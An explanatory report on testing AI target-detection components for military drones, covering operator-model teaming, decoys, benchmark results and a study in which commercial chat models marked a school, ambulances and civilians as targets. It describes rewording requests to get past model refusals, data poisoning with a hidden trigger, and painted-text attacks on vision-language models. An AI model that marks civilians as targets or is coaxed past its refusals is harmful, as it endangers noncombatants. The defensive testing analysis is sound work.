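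To measure how well operators can predict the model, testers can show them a scene without the model's boxes and ask whether the model will find the vehicle in it. Suppose the model finds the vehicle in 160 of 200 scenes. An operator who always answers "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time but will predict none of the 40 misses, so testers should report the share of misses predicted separately. Predicting misses is useful because an operator who knows that the model often misses vehicles under trees can search there by eye.

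Noticing an error as it happens is a different skill, and the manual requires evaluating whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The model may make too few errors in a short trial to test this, so testers can replay recorded video in which they know it made mistakes. They should include missed vehicles as well as false boxes, since misses are harder to notice, especially for operators who have come to rely on the boxes.

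The manual requires an evaluation of how effective the human and machine are as a team. To learn whether the team beats either one alone, testers need results for the operator, the model and the two together. Each soldier should do some runs with the model and some without, in varying order and on different video, so that practice doesn't favour one arrangement. The results might look like this:

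| | Operator alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles found, out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 88 |
| Other objects wrongly reported, out of 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 6 |

The team finds more vehicles than the operator alone but two fewer than the model alone, and it makes far fewer false reports than the model. Whether the team is better depends on how much harm a false report does, and the programme should settle that before the trial.

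The team also falls well short of its potential. If the operator and the model missed vehicles independently, at least one of them would find 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 98 percent, of the vehicles. But both tend to miss the hardest vehicles, so 98 percent is optimistic. Still, a gap of ten vehicles is a reason to check whether operators rejected correct boxes or stopped searching outside them.

Official guidance is less developed for this kind of testing than for testing the model itself. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the department's measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it fits a drone that flies and attacks by itself better than software that marks vehicles on a soldier's screen, even though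 the software depends more on the soldier.

### Camouflage, decoys and manipulated data

An opposing force in an operational test should act as a real enemy would, including by trying to deceive the model. A model may detect a vehicle whose camouflage fools a person, but it may also miss one that any soldier would notice. Testers can measure the effect of camouflage by flying a drone over the same vehicles with and without nets, in the same light, and comparing recall for the model and the operators.

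Decoys work by causing false reports. Suppose 10 tanks and 20 decoys are near the bridge, and the model reports 95 percent of the tanks and 70 percent of the decoys as tanks. It will average 9.5 correct reports and 14 false ones, so about 40 percent of its reports will be correct, before counting any false reports from ordinary trucks and sheds. Testers who measure the false-positive rate only on ordinary traffic would miss this. They should also record how many missiles the platoon wastes on decoys and how much time the operators spend on them.

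Good imitation vehicles are hard to get. DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable shells that match the shape, reflectivity and coatings of enemy air-defence vehicles, along with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. Its Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity, which supports the delivery of such surrogates and of captured or purchased foreign equipment, improved 77 representations of new and emerging threats and targets in fiscal 2025. But DOT&E reports that major rivals are developing weapons faster than testers can produce validated, detailed models of them.

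A shell, like a simulated image, can look right to people and still mislead a model. A shell with the right outline but smooth new paint could be easier or harder for a model to recognise than the real vehicle. Testers can check by running the model on recordings of the shell and on any available images of the real vehicle. If recall differs greatly between the two, results against shells are poor evidence of how well the model would recognise enemy vehicles.

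Testers also have to decide how much freedom to give the opposing force. With a script, every drone faces the same nets and decoys, so the testers can compare results. A free opponent can watch which vehicles the drone finds on the first day and try something else on the second. That is closer to war and can reveal weaknesses nobody thought to test for, but the testers may not be able to repeat what happened. They can start with scripted runs, then let the opponent improvise, and then use controlled conditions to repeat any trick that worked.

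The AI manual puts deliberate attacks on the model under live-fire testing. The name comes from firing real munitions at equipment, but many of these attacks involve no explosives. The tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". For the drone, the four named attacks might work as follows:

- Evasion means changing what the drone sees, or the data it receives, so that the model makes a mistake.
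- Data poisoning means corrupting the data used for training, validation or testing. A range trial with a finished drone can't easily test this. Testers need a copy of the training process, so they can insert corrupted examples and see whether the developer's checks catch them.
- Interrogation means putting many inputs to the model to learn how it behaves, as an enemy might do with a captured drone.
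- Extraction, in computer security, usually means copying a model or recovering its training data from its answers. The manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information from data using AI, which hardly describes an attack.

The manual also requires testers to consider how the data, the model and the sensors give an enemy more ways to attack. It refers to other manuals for general procedures, but the section on live-fire testing doesn't specify how skilled the attackers must be or how much they should know about the model. A programme could test with painted tarpaulins for an afternoon, or it could give an expert team the model's weights and a month to study them, which would provide much stronger evidence. A test report should therefore state what access and how much time the attackers had, and whether the operators noticed the attack and could switch to a safer mode.

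### What the published results contain

DOT&E's annual report, published in March 2026, covers all kinds of weapons. In fiscal 2025 the office had enough information to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems, and found four effective, four partially effective and three not effective. It judged the suitability of 13 systems and found three suitable. Over the previous nine years, it had found 53 percent of systems effective and 48 percent suitable.

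These totals don't show that weapons got worse. If each of the 11 systems had a 53 percent chance of being effective, four or fewer would pass about a fifth of the time. The same calculation gives about 6 percent for the suitability result, which is harder to attribute to luck, but the office evaluates different weapons each year. The totals also don't separate systems with AI components from the rest.

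In the report, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included test systems that differed from the fielded ones, too little data, and ranges or instruments that limited realism. Test plans also often covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical conditions. Any of these problems could seriously mislead testers of a vision model. For example, a trial of the uncompressed detector would not represent a drone that carries the compressed one, and a trial without snow would provide little evidence of recall in the Arctic.

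The Army's Air Launched Effects, one of the programmes in the report, closely resemble the drone in this example. They were small uncrewed aircraft meant to detect, identify, locate and report threats, alone or in teams, without direct intervention by an operator. The Army scheduled an operational demonstration for the summer of 2024 but cancelled it because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the programme moved to a purchasing route for urgent needs, and DOT&E removed it from the oversight list. The decision to cancel counts in the Army's favour, but it also means that the planned demonstration produced no results on how well the aircraft found threats.

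Other results exist but are not public. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program did special assessments of AI and machine-learning technologies in fiscal 2025 and shared its methods and outcomes with the organisations that had requested them. DOT&E also lists a piece of work for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The list marks the work as complete but gives only its title. DOT&E's judgement of effectiveness is classified for some conventional weapons, such as an update to the Navy's Aegis air-defence system.

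Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of the nets and decoys that defeat a detector would help an enemy choose them. That risk doesn't apply to disclosing whether a test took place, whether its conditions were adequate, or whether the tested model was the one that troops received. DOT&E already publishes the first two for many conventional weapons and could do the same for AI components.

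## How well general-purpose models find and classify targets

The easiest way to put a public model on a drone is to use it as it comes, without training it on any military images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight families of detectors work when used this way. Engineers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labelled pictures of the targets, or use it as a feature extractor, which means keeping only the part that turns an image into numbers and attaching a small classifier to it. A good result with one of these three options is weak evidence of how well the model would work with the other two.

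### Public detectors on unpublished military video

Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from the 80 STORE videos, the unpublished collection from France and Norway that Alblas and colleagues also used. Human annotators had labelled 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles in the frames, including tanks, howitzers, armoured carriers and civilian vans. The researchers merged all vehicles into one class, so a detector didn't have to tell a tank from a van.

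Six of the families belong to the YOLO series, a line of fast detectors. The other two use DETR, a design built on the transformer, the kind of network inside most language models. The developers had trained nearly all eight on a public collection of 328,000 everyday images, with labels such as car, apple and suitcase. YOLO-World comes closest to a chat model, since it lets the user type in the names of the objects it should look for, but none of the eight writes out its answers.

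The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shares with the human-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and a box usually counts as correct at 0.5 or more. To calculate average precision (AP), they then ranked the boxes by confidence, measured precision at each level of recall and averaged the results. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. Missed vehicles, false reports and badly placed boxes all lower the score, so an AP of 20 percent doesn't mean that the detector finds 20 percent of the vehicles.

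The researchers also fine-tuned each model on VisDrone, a civilian dataset of drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs. The table gives some of the models' AP, in percent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Air view, untuned | Air view, after VisDrone | Ground view, untuned | Ground view, after VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (large) | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLO11 (extra large) | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
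| YOLO-World (extra large) | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE DETR (medium) | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR (R50) | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR (R101) | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

Without fine-tuning, every model scored below 20 percent on aerial imagery. Training on VisDrone raised every model's score on aerial imagery but lowered it on ground-level imagery. A programme that fine-tunes a detector for drone video therefore can't assume that the detector will still work on a vehicle's camera.

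The models detected small objects much less accurately than large ones. On a stricter score that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the best untuned version of each model scored between 50 and 59 percent on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels. The same versions scored between 3 and 8 percent on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, which is how a truck several kilometres away appears to a drone.

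Part of that gap comes from the way IoU works. If a box is the right size but sits four pixels too far right and four too low, its IoU is 0.85 for an object 96 pixels square but 0.39 for one 16 pixels square. The box on the smaller object counts as a false report, even though an operator would see at once which vehicle it marked. Liezenga and colleagues noticed a similar problem with tanks. Human labellers had included the gun barrel and some models left it out, which lowered the score without making much difference to a soldier. A programme could reasonably accept a looser match for cueing an operator than for providing an aim point.

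The comparison between aerial and ground video is less certain than it appears in the table. All the aerial video came from 13 recordings at the French site, and all the ground video came from Norway, much of it in snow. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of viewpoint from the effect of location.

The researchers conclude that training on images of the military targets themselves is still crucial. The low scores are good evidence that public training data aren't enough, but the researchers didn't train any model on military images, so they haven't measured how much it would help. Their best indirect evidence is that training on VisDrone raised the best aerial score from 18.7 to 27.1 percent by supplying the right viewpoint, even though it shows the wrong vehicles. They also say that researchers have barely explored untuned vision-language models for this task.

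### A radar benchmark and a score of 98 percent

Fine-tuning produced a far higher score in Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*. The researchers trained LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model with 7.6 billion weights, to name vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. This kind of radar collects echoes from many angles and computes a grainy picture from them. These pictures look so unlike photographs that a human analyst may need months of training to read them.

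Adjusting all the weights would have taken at least 240 gigabytes of graphics memory. The researchers instead froze them and trained a small addition. For a frozen grid of weights W, the method learns two thin grids, A and B, and uses

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, but a BA of rank 8, the setting used here, needs only 65,536. Across the whole model the researchers trained 4.2 million weights, about 0.06 percent of the total, in 2.3 hours on one graphics card.

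The headline figure of 98 percent comes from the best of five versions saved during a single training run. The others scored as low as 92.6 percent, and the average was 95.8. Between the second and third versions, only 100 training steps apart, errors on the 2,778 test images fell from 205 to 51. The researchers chose the best version by its test score, and they warn that results selected this way often don't carry over to new data. Their second experiment is better evidence. They trained the model three times to write a short caption for each vehicle, stopped at a point fixed in advance, and got 98.0, 98.1 and 97.0 percent.

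The images come from MSTAR, a public collection that the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA made in 1995 and 1996. Several features of these images make the task easier than it would be on a battlefield. For each of the 11 types of object, the researchers used images of a single example, identified by its serial number. They trained the model on images taken at a radar angle of 17 degrees and tested it on images taken at 15 degrees. The model therefore had to recognise the same T-72 tank from a slightly different angle, not another T-72 with different equipment, mud or damage.

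Each object also sits in the centre of its own small image, so the model never had to search for it. Every image contains one of the 11 known objects (ten vehicles and a geometric test shape). There are no empty fields, sheds or unfamiliar trucks, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false-positive rate. The false-positive rate was the most important number in the earlier road example, where 199 in 200 objects were not targets.

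The model may also have used a clue that wouldn't exist in the field. In most of its errors, it confused two armoured vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The researchers had to convert the pictures of only these two types from raw data with a separate program, and they suspect that the model learned traces of the image compression. If so, those traces may have helped it distinguish these two types from the other nine.

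One of the saved versions produced names of vehicle types that don't exist, including "D-214" and "DMP-28", apparently by mixing pieces of real names. Software that looks up each type in a list of permitted targets would need a rule for names that aren't on the list. The model had also almost stopped answering questions after caption training. When asked whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, it nearly always repeated one of its trained captions. A buyer who chooses a general-purpose model for its flexibility should check that it can still do other tasks after fine-tuning.

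Ramirez and colleagues have good evidence that fine-tuning can quickly and cheaply teach a vision-language model to interpret images from an unfamiliar sensor. They did not train a narrow model on the same images for comparison. They mention a family of radar models with at most 89 million weights, less than one eightieth as many as the vision-language model has, and their study gives no reason to expect the larger model to do better in the field.

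### Chat models and the Minab images

In Vals AI's November 2026 study *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked commercial chat models, without any fine-tuning, to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government.

The drone test used about 200 camera views of a simulated battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The researchers built the scenes in 3D, used an image model to make them look more realistic and added the interference typical of drone video. They tested 14 models and also used some real footage from the war. As with any simulated video, someone still has to check whether models make the same mistakes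 on real video.

The main published measure for this test is the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* puts this share at 79 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on plain requests. Albeu gives 17 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI. Terrill (2026) reported in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the commercial models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked.

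These percentages measure willingness, which is different from accuracy. Suppose 100 images each show one tank and one ambulance. If one model marks both in 70 images and another marks only the tank in 70 images, both score 70 percent, although the first has a precision of 50 percent and the second of 100 percent. A third model might answer only six requests and get them all right. Its precision is perfect, but it finds six tanks in 100. For a model that sometimes refuses,

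overall recall = share of requests answered × recall when it answers

A drone guarding a bridge will miss a tank if its model refuses to identify it, though refusing is good behaviour when someone is trying to misuse a public chat service.

The researchers found serious accuracy errors. According to NDTV, the frames that Vals AI published show that Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medics and, in one scene, 14 civilians as targets. Models from several companies also marked surrendering soldiers. The frames show that these errors happen. To estimate how often a drone would make them, testers would need to know how many ambulances and civilians the models were shown and what share they marked, and the test would need a mix of objects like the one on a real road.

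The satellite test used real pictures of Minab, in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school in February 2026. The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, states that Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of the trials, or 69 percent, and that OpenAI's models never did.

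With only 32 trials, the 69 percent is uncertain. For a proportion p in n trials, Wilson's formula, a standard method, gives the 95 percent interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 22 out of 32, the interval runs from about 51 to 82 percent. For zero out of 32, it runs from 0 to about 11 percent, so even the OpenAI result doesn't rule out an occasional mark.

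Both intervals describe how the models would answer if asked the same questions about the same place many more times, not how often they mistake schools for military sites. Among 100 schools near military compounds, a model that marks the Minab school 69 percent of the time and never marks the other 99 would produce the same result in this test as a model that marks all 100 at that rate. Asking about Minab 3,000 more times would narrow the interval but wouldn't distinguish the two models. Because the sample contains only one school, testers would learn more about schools in general by adding sites than by adding trials, as with video frames from a single flight.

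According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers counted a building as marked if a box covered it or a point fell within its outline. This rule could give the same score to a model that recognised the compound but drew its box too wide (a localisation error) and a model that took the school itself for a military building (a classification error). Engineers would fix these errors in different ways, though either could put the school on a target list. The pictures dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the compound, so out-of-date images don't explain the error.

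OpenAI's models never marked the school when given plain requests, but this is poor evidence that they can recognise a school, because they often declined to mark anything in the drone scenes. Rewording the requests reduced refusals, and with one different wording three OpenAI models marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials.

### A change between versions

Models' willingness to mark targets also changed a great deal within a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 percent. (The 92 percent figure must come from a different set of responses than the 22 marks on the school, because no whole number out of 32 rounds to 92 percent.) Opus 5.5 was not necessarily worse at recognizing targets than its predecessor,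 since the pictures contain a real military compound and a response that marks something can be correct. But a team that had measured recall or false reports with the old version would have learned almost nothing about the new one.

NDTV reports that the researchers link the change to Anthropic's January 2026 rewrite of its "constitution", which describes how Claude should behave. They point out that the new version lacks the old one's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but the two versions differ in many other ways, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model with the old text to check. Anthropic's spokesperson did not directly answer Bloomberg's question about it.

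Anthropic said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and told TechCrunch that the results were not acceptable. It said it bans users who do this and had begun building more safeguards before the study came out. It also said that today's best models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the test assesses Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real operation. OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models for violence or unapproved national security work and is also developing safeguards against misuse with drones. Google said its models aren't designed or intended for these purposes. A Pentagon official would not comment on the report but said the department was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence inputs.

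Most of these replies are about who may use the models this way, and only Anthropic's remark about reliability concerns whether the answers are right. A ban on public users doesn't show how a model would perform for an authorised military customer. NDTV notes that the Pentagon has access to government versions, which the researchers couldn't test. The researchers also left out legal checks, human review and the rest of a real targeting process. New safeguards could sharply lower the marking rate on public models before anyone repeats the study, without making the models better at telling a school from a barracks.

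### Speed and hardware

A narrow detector can keep up with video on a very small computer. In a demonstration in Sweden, the start-up Scaleout Systems ran a small YOLO model on a board that hobbyists can buy. It claimed 30 frames a second and a delay of about 30 milliseconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone flies at about 20 metres a second, so it travels about 60 centimetres during that delay. The company's figures measure the detector's speed, not how many vehicles it found.

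Comparable measurements for vision-language models on drones are scarce. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports Vals AI's view that delays and limited onboard computing make general-purpose models hard to use for real-time targeting. The delay arises because a language model has to read nearly all its weights from memory to produce each token. Ramirez and colleagues compressed their model from about 30 gigabytes to 3.8, which is still 190 times the size of the compressed detector in the earlier example. On a processor that can read 100 gigabytes a second, each token would take at least 38 milliseconds. The name "ZSU-23-4", a Soviet anti-aircraft gun, is seven tokens long in that model, so it would take about 0.27 seconds. A list of ten vehicles with coordinates, at 15 tokens each, would take 5.7 seconds, during which the same drone would fly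 114 metres.

This is a rough minimum for one design and excludes the time needed to process the image. Smaller models, faster memory or shorter answers would reduce it. Companies are already flying larger models. TechSpot describes a demonstration in California in which the start-up Scout AI ran models of around 10 billion weights on a drone and a ground vehicle, directed by a model more than ten times as large. The drone destroyed its target. This one success shows that a model of this size can run on a drone, but it provides very little evidence about recall or delay.

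Shrinking a large image to fit a model also removes detail. LLaVA's image encoder takes pictures 336 pixels wide and divides them into patches 14 pixels square. If software shrinks a frame 1,920 pixels wide to fit, a truck 40 pixels long becomes 7 pixels long, half the width of a patch. Engineers can keep the detail by cutting the frame into tiles, but a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels makes 24 tiles, and processing them all may take too long for a drone team to spot distant vehicles in time.

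Speed matters less if the model runs on the ground rather than aboard a drone. Vals AI considers using chat models to label combat video in bulk, as training data for narrow targeting systems, a more immediate risk than putting them aboard drones. A detector trained on those labels would be fast and repeatable, but it would also learn the chat model's mistakes. If the chat model labelled ambulances as armoured carriers, the detector would too. Testers would miss the error if the same chat model had labelled the test images, because the detector's answers would match the labels. People should therefore label the independent test set themselves, or at least check its labels.

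A general-purpose model can also write the perception software. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote code to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle that someone had already marked in the first frame. The best model's code hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80 percent of launches, a similar vehicle moving at road speed in 47 percent, and one in low-contrast colours in 8 percent. Anthropic ran the tests in simulation and makes most of the models tested, and the tests measure programming more than vision. Even so, the low-contrast result suggests that a tracker should not be judged by targets that stand out from the background.

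### Repeatability

The Minab trials give some idea of how much a chat model's answers vary. Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times and left it unmarked 10 times, so two trials picked at random would disagree about 44 percent of the time. Some of this variation comes from differences between the trials, because the researchers used more than one picture and asked sometimes for coordinates and sometimes for boxes, in some cases with a limit of three targets. To measure repeatability alone, testers would have to send exactly the same image and request many times and count the different answers.

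Ramirez and colleagues turned off random token choice, which removed one source of variation. Their three caption models still differed because the researchers had reshuffled the training images for each one. The best model made 54 errors on the test set and the worst made 84. This kind of variation matters only when the developer retrains the model.

### Keeping only the image-reading part

Using a general-purpose model as a feature extractor avoids much of the delay and variation, because it removes the part that writes text. The remaining encoder turns each image into an embedding, the list of numbers that Alblas and colleagues used to group similar pictures. The engineers then train a small classifier on top. For an embedding z, it computes

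scores = Wz + b

with one score for each type of target. If z has 768 numbers and there are three types, W and b contain only 2,307 weights, so a few hundred labelled vehicles may be enough to train them. The component makes one pass through the encoder per image, can't invent a type that isn't on its list, and produces scores that engineers can calibrate and compare with a threshold. To find vehicles as well as classify them, it also needs a part that proposes boxes.

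Some evidence suggests that this works for classification. Ramirez and colleagues describe the winning entry in a 2024 contest for classifying vehicles in radar images, which adapted an encoder with 86 million weights. Its developers started from CLIP, a method that trains a model to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. They also fed in text descriptions of the radar echoes and tuned the encoder, so the entry lies somewhere between feature extraction and fine-tuning. The entry beat the others on the contest's images, but that doesn't show it would meet a performance requirement on a battlefield.

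The classifier can use only the information the encoder keeps. If two types of armoured vehicle built on the same hull produce nearly the same embedding, no choice of W will reliably separate them, and engineers have to fine-tune or replace the encoder. Embeddings also carry information about things other than the target. When Alblas and colleagues grouped their images from Ukraine, the groups largely matched the three source videos. If most of the tanks in a small classifier's training data came from one video and most of the trucks from another, it could learn to recognise the video instead of the vehicle. Engineers can reduce that risk by training on each type of vehicle in many recordings, and can check for it by testing on recordings not used in training.

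## Would the tests catch a general-purpose model in a perception role?

A military can put a general-purpose model into a targeting chain in several ways, and the way it chooses affects how likely testers are to discover a mistake. Three cases cover most of the possibilities:

- Case A, the untuned model: a company takes out the drone's vehicle detector and installs a vision-language model without further training. A prompt tells the model to list the armoured vehicles in each frame and give their coordinates.
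- Case B, the adapted detector: engineers keep the image-reading part of a general-purpose model, add a part that draws boxes, and train the result on labelled military vehicles. It produces boxes, scores and types from a fixed list, like any narrow detector.
- Case C, the ranking model: the drone keeps its narrow detector, but the detections go to targeting software, where a language model rewrites the labels and ranks the results. "Truck, 0.62" might become "probable missile launcher" at number three on an officer's list.

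A full operational test would probably expose the untuned model, because its faults are large and show up on a test range. The adapted detector would face the same tests as a narrow detector and pass them about as often. The ranking model is the most likely to go undetected, mainly because there may be no requirement to test it.

### Scope, documents and training data

The AI manual excludes generative AI, so its rules don't cover the untuned model or the ranking model, and it is unclear whether they cover the adapted detector. This scope determines which of the later checks are compulsory. The untuned model still goes through an operational test as part of the drone, but the ranking model may arrive as office software and get no operational test. NATO's policy is broader. Lawfare reports that the alliance revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to account for advances including generative AI,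 but NATO leaves the testing to its members.

The Department of Defense's manual requires the test strategy for the components it covers to include model cards and data cards. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, its limits and its results in relevant conditions. A data card explains where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it. The vendor of a chat model can usually supply something similar, but the results will cover coding, mathematics and general knowledge rather than detecting tanks under camouflage nets. For example, War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. These results justify caution about using a model to write intelligence summaries, but they don't help predict how many trucks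 it will miss.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that relying on general benchmarks misunderstands how defence testing works. Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, used to work on the safety of nuclear and aviation systems. She and Myers West point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no certificate for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles is no evidence that it can find targets.

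The chat model's card gives no figure for vehicle recall, which is useful to know before anyone signs a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require a standard card, listing known failure modes, before the government awards a contract. The adapted detector's engineers could thoroughly document how they trained it on military vehicles, but for the base model they could only repeat what its developer had disclosed. The ranking model is harder to document because its task depends on the data feeds and the prompt, and a card can't describe questions that officers first ask after it is written.

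Testing the untuned model on new video ensures that the test images weren't in its training data, but doesn't reveal the gaps in that secret data. Testers of the adapted detector can inspect the labelled vehicle images used to adapt it, but not the images used to train the base model.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial models therefore lack traceability, a record of everything that went into a military system. They warn that an adversary could plant corrupted examples in data that developers collect from the web, or that people paid to rate a model's answers could skew the model with bad ratings.

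One possible result is a hidden trigger. Suppose someone has corrupted the base model so that it ignores any vehicle carrying a certain painted symbol, and the fault survives the later training on military vehicles. The adapted detector might still find 97 percent of tanks without the symbol. Neither 60 trials nor 6,000 would reveal the fault unless one of the vehicles happened to carry the symbol. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research demonstrations of such attacks but no case from a fielded weapon, so it is hard to say how likely this is. But a detector trained only on images the military collected itself would give an adversary fewer chances to plant such a fault.

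### Speed, accuracy and repeatability

A bench test on the drone's own processor might rule out the untuned model before any flight test. Suppose the model takes 5.7 seconds to list the vehicles in a frame and finds a given vehicle in 90 percent of frames. If the component reports a vehicle only after three detections in a row, the average wait is 3.7 frames, or 21 seconds. An operator who has 30 seconds to decide from when the vehicle comes into view would then have nine seconds left on average.

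The delay does more damage when vehicles travel in a column. At 10 metres a second, each vehicle moves 57 metres between frames. If the vehicles are 50 metres apart, each one ends up close to where the one ahead was in the last frame, so a simple tracker will confuse them.

The adapted detector can be fast enough for video, and the same bench test would confirm that. The ranking model runs on servers, where a few seconds hardly matter, so a good speed result is little evidence of whether officers should trust its list.

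Accuracy tests work on an untuned general-purpose model much as they do on any detector, as long as testers count a refusal to answer as a miss. They won't reveal weaknesses in untested conditions or show whether a narrow detector would have done better. Khlaaf and colleagues state that models built for a specific military purpose are more effective at a given task, but they don't report a comparison on vehicles.

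Testers need a different measure for the ranking model. Suppose an area contains 50 real targets, and the detector finds 40 of them along with 160 other objects. The ranking model sorts the 200 detections, and officers have time to look at the top 50. If 30 of those are real targets, 60 percent of what the officers see is correct, compared with 20 percent of the unsorted list, so they will probably like the software. But they see only 60 percent of the real targets in the area, although the detector found 80 percent. The model ranked the other ten detected targets below the top 50, and testers will notice only if they score the whole list against known positions.

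Even then, testers can't easily score the order itself. Two experienced officers may disagree about whether a missile launcher or a fuel depot should come first, so the test agency has to agree an answer key before the trial. Relabelling is also a problem, because once the software has replaced "truck, 0.62" with "probable missile launcher", the officer no longer sees how doubtful the detection was. Testers should keep both labels for every object and count how often the change was an improvement.

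Repeatability matters most for models whose words are sampled at random. One model might have a recall of 80 percent because it always misses the same fifth of the vehicles, while another might have an 80 percent chance of finding any vehicle on each attempt. A test that shows each vehicle once gives both models the same score. If the drone looks three times, the first model still finds 80 percent of the vehicles, but the second finds 99 percent of them at least once, because its chance of missing a vehicle all three times is 0.2³.

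The same randomness raises the number of false reports. If the model has a 5 percent chance of marking an ambulance on each look, it has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of marking it at least once in 20 looks. Testers can detect both effects by giving the model the same images many times. The AI manual's instruction on random behaviour concerns differences between training runs, so testers could follow it without showing the finished model any image twice. The adapted detector gives nearly identical boxes each time, so repeating images would reveal little about it. For the ranking model, testers can shuffle a list of detections and check whether the ranking changes.

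### How often a weak component passes

Whether testers catch a poor component also depends on luck, especially in a small trial. Suppose the programme can afford runs with only 16 armoured vehicles, and the component passes if it finds at least 14. If the trials are independent and its true recall is r, its chance of passing is the sum of the chances of 14, 15 and 16 hits:

P(pass) = 120r¹⁴(1 − r)² + 16r¹⁵(1 − r) + r¹⁶

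| True recall | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 96% |

This small test almost always rejects a terrible component, but one that misses a fifth of the vehicles passes about a third of the time. If half the components tested have a recall of 0.80 and half have 0.95, then 27 percent of those that pass will be the weaker ones. If the company can submit a component with a recall of 0.80 three times unchanged, its chance of passing at least once is 73 percent. If the test instead required finding 59 vehicles out of 59, the same component would pass about twice in a million attempts.

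More trials don't help as much with a weakness that appears only in certain conditions. Suppose the component fails half the time when vehicles are under nets at dusk, and each trial has a 5 percent chance of taking place in those conditions. The chance of such a failure in any one trial is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent. The chance of seeing none in a 60-trial test is 0.975⁶⁰, or about 22 percent. The chance of seeing exactly one is about 34 percent, and testers could easily dismiss it as an ordinary miss.

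Testers can improve these odds by choosing the conditions instead of leaving them to chance. If they schedule ten of the 60 trials at dusk with nets, the component will get through all ten without a failure only about once in 1,000 tests. But they need some idea of which conditions might cause failures. With a narrow detector, they can compare the training video with the operating envelope and concentrate on conditions the video doesn't cover. They can do part of this for the adapted detector, using its labelled vehicles. With the untuned model they have to guess, so they are less likely to find its weak spots in the same number of flights.

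### The opposing force and the operators

Nets, smoke and decoys are as good a test of the untuned model and the adapted detector as of a narrow one. A vision-language model may also be vulnerable to misleading text, because it can read writing in a picture. An enemy might paint "ambulance" on the roof of a tank, for example. The opposing force in a test will probably try this only if someone tells it what kind of model the drone carries. An enemy may already know, and can practise against the model if it is on public sale.

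Khlaaf and colleagues go further and claim that attackers can always construct attacks that work on every existing general-purpose model, even after fine-tuning. This claim is very broad, and an attack that works on a clean digital image may fail against a moving camera in poor light. A test agency could check the claim by giving an expert team the adapted detector's base model and time to attack the detector.

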